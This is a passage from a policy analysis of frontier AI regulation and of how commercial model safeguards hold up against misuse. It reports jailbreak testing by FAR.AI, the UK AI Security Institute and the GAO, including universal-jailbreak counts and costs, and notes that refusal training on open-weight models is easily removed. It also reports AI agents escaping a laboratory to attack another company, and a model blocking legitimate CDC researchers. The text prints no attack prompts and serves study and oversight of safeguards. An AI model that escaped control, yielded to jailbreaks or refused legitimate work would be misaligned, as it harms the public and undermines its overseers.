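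SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Each large developer defines substantial modification in its own framework. A company might reasonably decide that a new search tool doesn't qualify, then make the same decision about the next ten additions, and end up with a product far more capable than the one it tested. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, but a product that changes every week could change a great deal between reviews.

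Repeating every safety test after every small change would be impractical. A regulator could instead require new tests after a fixed period, or whenever a model's score on some standard task rises by a set amount. These tests would still not cover a customer's private scaffolding, because the developer may never see it.

### Developers abroad

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer has no geographical limit, so it covers a company in any country that uses enough computation. But the attorney general has to bring a civil case to collect a penalty, and a foreign company with no offices, staff or bank accounts in California could ignore the judgment.

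The EU can reach somewhat further, because the AI Act applies to any company that puts models on the European market, wherever it is based. A provider that wants European customers has a reason to comply. That incentive is weaker for a developer that publishes an open-weight model for anyone to download for free. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, acknowledged to Mission Local that countless such models are already freely available, many of them made by developers overseas.

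Because of these four gaps, the law may reduce the risk from amateurs more than the risk from the people most able to do serious harm. A skilled group can use any of the gaps to find the least regulated model that is good enough for its purpose. Someone with little skill is more likely to use a popular commercial product, which one of the large regulated companies probably runs.

### Regulating companies instead of models

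Some of these gaps would shrink if duties applied to a company as a whole. A regulator would decide whether a company does frontier work, perhaps based on its yearly spending on AI research or the total computation it uses. A company that does would have to manage the risks of all its AI work, including models in testing, models it never releases and new tools for old models.

A company could train ten specialized models with 5 × 10²⁵ operations each, and SB 53 wouldn't apply because none of them reaches California's threshold. Yet the company would have used 5 × 10²⁶ operations in total and would probably employ people who could build a frontier model whenever they wanted to. A company-based rule would cover it, and would also make it harder to avoid duties by splitting one model into several or by stopping a training run just below the threshold.

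Whether a dangerous model stays secure depends on the company's practices, such as how it guards its network, who can access the weights, and whether an engineer who raises an alarm gets an answer. The company involved received warning signs before the Hugging Face attack but mishandled them. A rule about the properties of a model would have done little to prevent that.

California already regulates frontier AI partly by company rather than by model. The revenue test applies to a company together with its affiliates, and the framework covers matters such as internal governance. But coverage still depends on the model, because a developer must first train one above the computation threshold.

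Company-based regulation does not cover a small firm that reaches a dangerous capability cheaply, or an individual who modifies somebody else's model. Companies can also restructure to fall outside it. SB 53 treats two firms as affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both, so a large company that pays for a laboratory's computing but holds only a minority stake might not count as an affiliate. Spending on AI research is harder to verify than the size of a single training run, because a company can classify the same engineers as working on something else. A regulator that has identified the right companies still has to know which of their models are dangerous, so tests of individual models remain necessary. It seems best to use a company-level test to decide who has general duties and a model-level test to decide where the strictest safeguards apply.

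### Whether the penalties deter

When a rule does cover a company, the company may still break it. Economists describe the choice with a simple condition. Let p be the probability that the authorities detect and punish a violation, F the penalty, and g what the company gains by breaking the rule. A company that cares only about money will obey if:

p × F > g

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, or about 13 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. The legislature had considered a maximum of $10 million before cutting the figure, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The higher maximum would have equaled a little over two hours of revenue.

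| Maximum penalty | Amount for a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 39 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.2 billion | 11 days |
| California Unfair Competition Law, per violation | $2,500 | 2 seconds |

Suppose a company could earn an extra $50 million in profit by skipping a safety test that its framework requires and releasing a model a month early. Under SB 53, a single violation would be profitable even if the state always caught it. Under the EU's maximum fine, a chance of punishment above about 4% would deter the company. These figures are illustrative, and regulators rarely impose the maximum, but the difference between the two laws is large enough that it would remain even if the figures changed considerably.

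The size of a penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. In the OpenAI case, the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 self-reported incidents counted as one violation, the penalty for one defendant would be $200,000. If the court instead counted each customer reached by a misleading statement, and there were a million such customers, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

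Bonta has also asked the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. This would not fully solve the problem of small fines if some violations go undetected. A company that loses its gain whenever it is caught pays F + g with probability p, so the condition becomes p × (F + g) > g. With a gain of $50 million and a fine of $1 million, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 98%. At lower odds, the company still profits on average because it keeps the full gain from undetected violations.

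SB 53 fines developers up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, hiding an incident or ignoring their own framework. The San Francisco Public Press divided that maximum by 50 deaths and arrived at $20,000 per life, which is misleading because the penalty is not for causing deaths. Under SB 53, these duties add to those imposed by other laws, so victims could still sue and prosecutors could still bring charges.

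Companies also care about more than fines. A developer found to have broken the law could lose customers, employees, insurance and government contracts, and its managers may want to obey the law simply because it is the law. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told the San Francisco Public Press that even a low fine sends a message. That seems right for large public companies in ordinary times, but it is less reassuring when a company is short of money or convinced that a competitor is about to overtake it, because cutting corners is most tempting then.

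Because each company writes its own framework, the penalty for ignoring it gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to violate. A company that promises to stop a release if more than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed takes a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer promise avoids. A company can also change its promise, and SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. The public might therefore learn that a safety rule has been relaxed only after the company has acted on the relaxed rule.

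### How violations come to light

Even a very large penalty deters nobody if p is close to zero. SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, as the advocacy group ARI objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). ARI expected the state to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The legislature had removed a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill. At the hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

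Whistleblowers could help, but SB 53's special protections cover only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* notes that this leaves out thousands of other staff, as well as freelancers and outside partners. A data-centre engineer might be the first to notice that someone has copied a model's weights, but would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

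Companies may also black out parts of the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They have to describe what they removed and keep the original for five years, but SB 53 doesn't give officials a routine right to read the original. An investigator could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason for suspicion.

A more basic problem is that incident reporting depends on the developer noticing the incident. The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers it, and OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. A company with poor monitoring will discover and report fewer incidents and look safer than a careful competitor. Regulators in other industries deal with this by setting minimum standards for monitoring and inspecting companies' records. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it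 identifies incidents but lets the developer set the standard.

A subpoena after a famous attack gave the state information that routine reporting had not. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI told Bonta's office about more than 80 losses of control after the office started investigating. His office also told the Los Angeles Times that the company had not answered detailed questions, and that the known attacks might be only "the tip of the iceberg". These claims come from one side of a legal dispute.

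### Enforcement bodies and actions so far

As of December 2026, the OpenAI lawsuit is the most important action by an American state over the safety of a frontier developer's testing, and it relies on laws that were not written specifically for AI. These laws have no computation threshold, they cover internal testing, and they let a judge order a company to change what it does. But they are also slow and unpredictable. Bonta sued four months after the attack, the case could take years, and nobody knows whether a court will accept that testing software can be a public nuisance.

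New York's dedicated office might eventually hire staff who understand the technology. A regulator needs such staff because it has to judge whether a framework is adequate before it can tell whether a company has followed it. But the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, so neither state has had any violations to pursue.

A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Because the FTC is a consumer-protection agency, it is better placed to punish a company for deceiving the public about its safeguards than to decide how strong those safeguards should have been. SB 53 does not apply where Congress has preempted it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

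The European Commission has stronger tools. It has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, a year after providers' duties began. It can request documents and other information from a provider, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider that gives incorrect or misleading answers. The Commission can use information requests to look for problems before anyone has complained, which California has no way to do, and a request doesn't imply that the company has broken the law.

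These bodies enforce different duties, so adding them together overstates the protection. California can investigate whether a company lied about its framework, the FTC whether it deceived consumers, and the EU whether it reduced risk adequately before selling in Europe. If an American company is honest about a weak framework and has not released its model, none of them might have an obvious case.

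### What voluntary testing leaves open

Early government access to models under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so a developer that refuses it breaks no rule. F is therefore zero in the deterrence condition, and only the company's reputation and its relations with officials influence its decision. The government can compel developers by other means, as it did in its June 2026 order against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but that order applied to a single model and did not create a general testing requirement.

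Britain has the same difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models with the developer's cooperation, often before release. Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute before releasing it. A company may have good reasons for such a decision, such as having already tested a similar model or shared the new one with another government, but an outsider cannot tell whether it does. Because the institute cannot require companies to submit models, it also gets the least evidence about the companies most likely to be hiding something.

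The American government has published no criteria for its review, which is a problem even for developers that want to take part. Nolan reported that smaller laboratories have complained about the secrecy. A developer can't tell in advance whether its model will qualify or what result would worry the reviewers, and competitors can't check that everyone gets the same treatment. There is a good argument for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them and a foreign government could learn what American officials can detect. It is much harder to see why the procedure, the deadlines and the general standard need to be secret.

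Voluntary investigations after an incident have similar limits. OpenAI let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, study the Hugging Face attack, and their 91-page analysis revealed a great deal about how the agents cooperated. But OpenAI let them examine only the period of 7–13 July, according to Fortune, or 26 June–13 July, according to Mission Local. Both periods exclude May, when OpenAI had noticed irregular activity. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure, which are the things a regulator would most want to know.

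### The defence that SB 53 is for gathering evidence

Supporters of SB 53 would object that much of this criticism judges the law by the wrong standard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave society exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose what they know, so that later laws can be better. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. One of Ziosi's co-authors has since moved to the California agency that receives incident reports and another to Anthropic, while an adviser has joined OpenAI.

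The argument is strong. In 2025 nobody knew which safety practices worked, so a detailed rulebook from that year would probably look foolish by now. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes the case from a free-market position and favors rules based on demonstrated risks over hypothetical ones. Outsiders have already used the published frameworks to compare companies and found, for example, that none stated how much risk it would accept. SB 53 also created legal duties where there had been only promises, so the attorney general at least has grounds to sue if a company abandons its framework.

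But a law meant to collect evidence should collect it well, and the Hugging Face case was a fairly easy test. Hundreds of AI agents escaped from a laboratory and attacked another company, yet the reporting system received no report that the law required. Most of the law's definition of an incident applies only after someone is hurt, so evidence of biological misuse would come only once there were casualties. The law's defenders could fix this without abandoning their approach by adding a duty to report stolen weights and serious near misses. This would place little burden on developers and would not tell them how to build anything. Ziosi herself argues that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

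Wiener believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. It would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. He may be right, but he wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he made this claim, and an audit might have missed the flaw that the agents used. Governor Newsom's office responded that the state had designed SB 53 to adapt as threats change. The first opportunity for that comes on 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. If the definition stays as it is, those summaries could include very few incidents.

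## How well safeguards on commercial models resist misuse

Most rules against misuse work only as well as the safeguards on the model. A developer has the most control over a model it hosts on its own computers. Users reach the model over the internet without getting the weights, so the developer can check every request and cut off anyone it distrusts.

### The layers on a hosted model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's three GPT-5.6 models, describes an unusually full set of safeguards. Sol is the most capable of the three.

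OpenAI trains each model to refuse dangerous requests. When the company tested Sol with its other safeguards switched off, the model responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts, compared with 95.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.5.

A separate system checks conversations while the model is running. A fast classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking. A slower reasoning model then checks whether the answer breaks OpenAI's policy and blocks it if so. For Sol, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. If these show a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer until a second check decides whether to block it.

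On a set of examples that OpenAI chose to be difficult, its whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases, missing about 1 in 20 and 1 in 5. These aren't failure rates for ordinary use, where cases would not be selected for difficulty, and the model itself would have refused some of the requests in the set. OpenAI built the set from real conversations, past investigations and invented examples, so it can't include a kind of misuse that nobody at the company has noticed or imagined.

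The other layers deal with the user. OpenAI looks for worrying patterns in an account's activity and may restrict or ban the account. It also reserves some sensitive help for people and organizations it has vetted, such as security researchers who have verified their identity. It still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous requests.

| Layer | Information it uses | What it can miss |
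|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The current conversation | Who the user is and what he has asked elsewhere |
| Input and output classifiers | Requests, answers and sometimes the model's activations | Intentions that the conversation doesn't reveal |
| Account monitoring | One account's activity over time | The same person's other accounts, and his use of other companies' models |
| Identity checks | Evidence of who the user is | What a correctly identified person plans to do |
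| Restricted access | The results of vetting | A vetted user who turns malicious, or a thief using his account |

OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because all the layers enforce the same company policy. A dangerous subject that the policy overlooks could get past every layer.

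### Identical requests from different people

The hardest limit on safeguards, and the source of the misuse-use tradeoff, is that a harmful request and a legitimate one can be identical. A virologist whose experiment has failed might ask a model the same question as someone trying to grow the same virus as a weapon. Only information about the user can distinguish the two, which is why OpenAI has vetted-access programmes.

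Harmful requests are hard to pick out, even when they look slightly different from legitimate ones, because they are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million biology questions come from people planning an attack, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 malicious questions and about 100,000 legitimate ones, so only about one flagged question in 1,000 would be malicious. Blocking every flagged question would annoy many scientists, and having staff review each one would require a large team.

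Safeguards on commercial models sometimes let dangerous requests through and sometimes block legitimate ones. The Next Web reported that biology experts judged some of ChatGPT's answers about poisons "dangerously accurate", while Claude blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only dangerous answers. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of more than 1,000 harmful prompts written by experts, avoids this problem by pairing each prompt with a similar harmless one and scoring models on both.

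OpenAI's figures for its models without the outer layers show the trade-off. Sol answered 98.9% of harmless biology prompts, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but did slightly worse on severe prompts. A better model can improve on both measures, and OpenAI claims that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, did so. According to Astra's system card, OpenAI also trained the model to be more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This uses information that a single request doesn't contain, but it doesn't help against an attacker whose account looks ordinary.

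### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Developers usually test their own safeguards using different methods, which makes it hard to compare companies. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test.

Researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A computer assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester put together the other 500. The team tried the attacks on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They first tested each attack on eight requests per area. Attacks that worked on at least half went on to a second round of 24 requests, and those that passed went on to a final round of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak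 if it succeeded on at least 75% of the final set in one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

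The last two costs are statistical lower limits, because the search found nothing. All four costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The gap between models is still very large. Expertise also made a big difference on the two weaker models. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones.

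The count of universal attacks is probably too low. Timm and colleagues used automated graders to identify harmful answers and checked them against 600 answers labelled by people. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. At that miss rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail to qualify as universal. They argue that the errors don't affect the models' ranking, since the graders' error rates were similar across models.

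They did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Jailbreaks have sometimes made models less competent, which would give some protection, but that effect seems to be disappearing. OpenAI measured it by switching off blocking and giving Sol a set of hacking tasks. The model completed 83.0% of them under the best universal jailbreak the company's automated search had found, and 83.6% without it.

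Deciding which requests are harmful is also difficult. Two experts rated each of the more technical requests, and they agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where the same knowledge has ordinary industrial uses. The 75% threshold should keep a few doubtful requests from changing the result.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies credits investment in safeguards for improvements in models' resistance to misuse. Differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance that he examined. FAR.AI's findings on two companies fit this explanation. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), it reported critical weaknesses in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. Less than a year later, it found no universal jailbreak in either company's flagship model.

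### Government testers with inside information

The UK AI Security Institute also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found universal jailbreaks for the cyber safeguards in every round. Its testers often found them within hours, according to OpenAI. Some of the jailbreaks worked throughout long hacking tasks and appeared to leave the model's skill intact.

This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, because the institute's testers had much more information. They could read the monitoring model's reasoning, knew the exact wording of the policy, and learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outside attacker mostly learns whether he got an answer. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which skilled attackers would use.

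The timing may also have mattered. OpenAI worked on fixing the jailbreaks the institute had reported before it launched the model, and FAR.AI ran its test afterwards, in the week of 13 July. The institute still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks succeeded, but that result applies only to the kinds of attack it tried. Even for those, the true success rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence. FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so that rate would mean about 300,000 working attacks, although many would be nearly identical. The sample is also far too small to show that the safeguards achieve the failure rate of 1 in 10,000 that the earlier calculation called for.

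Tests of GPT-5.5 had produced the same pair of results. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the UK institute had found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, and a configuration problem then prevented the institute from checking OpenAI's fix.

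Davies said that his team had broken every frontier model it tested, though doing so took increasing effort. The best safeguards therefore seem to make misuse slower and harder, but not impossible. This is still valuable because a lone amateur might give up where a state intelligence service would not, and a longer search for a weakness gives the developer more chances to notice the attempt.

Government testing has also led to improvements. After US and UK government testers found a severe universal jailbreak, Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard system instead of patching it, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*.

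Such results go out of date quickly, because newer models can be more or less resistant than older ones. A developer that relies on last year's test may assume protection that its current model has lost. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, on its own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol only 59%. These figures measure the resistance that comes from the models' training, not from the full set of safeguards. With the later GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened in some respects and had to adjust what the models refuse, according to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

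Counting universal jailbreaks also leaves out narrower ones. In June 2026, Amazon reportedly found a way to make Claude Fable 5 carry out searches for software weaknesses that its safeguards should have blocked. The discovery led to the US government's order against the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave no more help than other public models did. On 1 July, about two weeks before FAR.AI's test, Anthropic restored access with a new system for detecting such attempts.

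### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested what persistent users could get from AI products that anyone can buy. Its investigators used Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 (in May, according to Hindustan Times) without telling the companies. The GAO finished its report on 16 October and released it on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

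The investigators randomly assigned two of the products to a scenario with mass casualties and two to one with severe economic damage. All four resisted somewhat by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. After consulting experts and checking what they safely could, they judged the resulting attack plans largely viable.

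The models often refused the GAO's requests, but investigators still got the information they wanted, Kevin Walsh of the GAO said in an interview covered by FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. He said that one company had reviewed more than 300 of the GAO's prompts and counted about a third of the responses as refusals, a third as redirections towards something less harmful and a third as harmless answers. The company and the GAO evidently disagreed about which answers were harmless. Walsh also thought that current technology couldn't work out the motive behind a question.

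Anthropic objected that the GAO had no comparison group working without a chatbot, so nobody can tell how much the AI contributed. This is a serious gap because the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the products. The test shows that capable adults could get past the safeguards within a day, but it doesn't show that doing so made them much more dangerous than a search engine would have.

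The companies replied that they had improved their products since the spring. OpenAI reran the requests that had produced three responses it considered policy violations, and GPT-6 Astra refused them. That's encouraging, but a real attacker would have changed his requests after being refused. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it moderates accounts according to risk and considered the GAO's paid US accounts lower-risk than free or foreign ones. An attacker in the United States could presumably buy the same kind of account.

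### The weakest widely available model

An attacker needs to get past the safeguards on only one capable model. Suppose four companies sell equally capable models, and three of them stop 99.9% of attackers while the fourth stops only half. Someone who tries all four will succeed at least half the time. Even if the first three companies made their safeguards perfect, the attacker's chances would barely change.

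For this reason, *AI Security Leaderboard*'s most important result may be the $58 figure for Grok, even though two models performed far better. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, describes a race between an attacker looking for a vulnerable model and security staff trying to detect the attacker. The staff are at a disadvantage because each company sees only its own customers' activity. One refused request at each of three companies might not alarm any of them, and a ban from ChatGPT doesn't close an account with Grok.

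Safeguards were uneven in simpler tests too. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* covered tests from late 2025 in which researchers posed as people planning violence. On average, the chatbots gave practical help about 75% of the time. Perplexity gave such help in every case and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses.

The model with the weakest safeguards matters only if it is capable enough for the attacker's purpose. A chatbot with no safeguards and little knowledge of biology adds nothing to a biological threat. Protection also varies by type of harm. FAR.AI's expert-built attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. It found none on Grok 4.5, although the newer model did no better in the other areas. The least protected model that can provide serious help with a given harm therefore sets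 the level of protection against it. That model may be an open-weight one rather than a hosted one, since people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

Much of the gap in protection between hosted models looks avoidable. FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use. The best-protected companies needed more than a year of steady investment to build their layers of defence, but a company that starts now can copy much of their work.

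### Misuse that developers catch

Developers' reports of banned accounts and disrupted operations supplement test results with some cases of actual misuse. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that North Korean agents had used Claude to fake applications for jobs at technology companies abroad, and that it had also been used in ransomware, according to Arutz Sheva's Hebrew-language report *יועץ החדש לטרוריסטים?*. Criminals use jailbreaks as well as ordinary requests. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* notes that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

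ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes three other cases that became public only after someone had been hurt. Investigators found that the man behind the January 2025 Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas had consulted ChatGPT. A 16-year-old in Finland spent months working on his plans with a chatbot before he stabbed three girls at a school in May 2025. The family of a child wounded in a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role.

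These cases prove that misuse happens, but they can't show how often safeguards fail. Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many people attempted misuse and how many succeeded undetected. A developer that catches 100 attackers would publish the same report whether it missed another 10 (9% of the total) or another 900 (90%). A rise in caught cases is also ambiguous, since it could come from more misuse or from better monitoring.

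Cases that the police discover independently could help estimate how much misuse a developer's monitoring catches. If the police found 20 serious cases and the developer had already flagged five of them, its monitoring would seem to catch about a quarter. But police cases aren't a random sample, because they mostly involve people who carried out an attack or made a mistake that exposed them. Developers would also have to search their old records for each case and publish the cases they had missed. California's law doesn't require this, and companies have an obvious reason not to do it voluntarily.

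## How dangerous capabilities spread beyond regulated companies

Someone who can't get past the safeguards on the best commercial models can wait for a similar model without safeguards. How long they wait depends on how fast capabilities spread beyond the few companies that develop them first. Capabilities spread when developers publish open-weight models, train new models on the answers of existing ones, or smuggle or rent chips that export rules forbid them to buy. Thieves may also copy a model's weights.

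### Frontier capability and fixed capability

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of training the world's most capable model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. But matching an existing model gets cheaper over time, because chips and training methods improve and later developers can copy what worked.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses this difference to separate two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the best model at a given time, whatever it can do, while a fixed-capability target is a set level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. Preventing misuse means dealing with the fixed capability, because a terrorist only needs a model good enough for his plan. Toner observes that a task may need a world-class computing cluster at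 first and run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

A compute threshold works poorly against a fixed capability for the same reason. Suppose the first model with some dangerous ability needs 3 × 10²⁶ training operations, three times California's threshold, and better methods cut this requirement to a third each year. Two years later, a developer could reach the same ability with about 3 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside SB 53. The legislature could keep lowering the threshold, but each time the law would cover more developers, most of them small and harmless.

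Using a given capability also gets cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of running two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. These figures use advertised prices for running the models, so they show what an attacker might pay and exclude developers' training costs.

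### The adaptation buffer

The *adaptation buffer* is Toner's term for the time between when people learn that a dangerous capability is coming and when it becomes widely available. During that time, people can prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do.

Suppose researchers see clearly in January that models will soon be able to plan a certain kind of attack. A closed model gains this ability in June, and an open-weight model gains it in December. The buffer is 11 months. If nobody had foreseen the ability before the closed model appeared, the buffer would have been six months.

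Governments and developers can therefore lengthen the buffer by delaying its end, for instance by waiting longer before publishing weights, or by using better forecasts to start it earlier. Toner praises companies for running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. She judged that the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun when she wrote.

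Forecasts can be wrong, though. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a hacking test called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass it, but GPT-6.2 Astra passed on its first try. Toner acknowledges that the buffer can also shrink without a new release, if somebody discovers a technique that makes already released models much better at hacking.

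### Open-weight releases

Researchers measure how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by finding the earliest closed model with a similar score and counting the time between the two releases.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, measures how far open-weight models lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch index for hacking skills. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag in days.

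| Source | Skill measured | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The true lag in general capability may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. The private results may overstate it, however, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

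It's also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of 6–10 months in hacking for models released between January and September 2025, so open-weight developers had narrowed the gap by mid-2026. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the general lag of Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, could grow from 3–6 months to 9. Some developers are becoming less willing to release their weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model but took 96 days with Llama 3.1, and its newer Muse Spark is closed, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

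A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on a simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best models averaged 20 successes at the most severe kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, while Kimi K3 had none.

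Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. That spring, according to the institute, GPT-5.5 had become only the second model of any kind to finish one of AISI's multi-step simulations. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The simulated network was small and had no active defenders, so the model would be less likely to succeed against a real company.

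### Safeguards on published models

Once a model's weights are published, its main remaining safeguard is its training to refuse harmful requests, which AISI says people with the weights can often reverse easily. In a Financial Times test in May 2026, removing the safeguards took minutes. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to remove them. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from attempting attacks.

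A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so an attacker has less to unlock. AISI tested this on open-weight models of proteins and found that it was effective and selective but might not survive further training. Someone with the missing data and the skill to use it might put the knowledge back. That is still harder than removing a model's refusals, so filtering may stop amateurs for longer than it stops experts.

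A model's size also limits who can run it after release. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people who want to use it have to rent hardware or go through a hosting company. This obstacle is temporary, because smaller models eventually gain the same capabilities.

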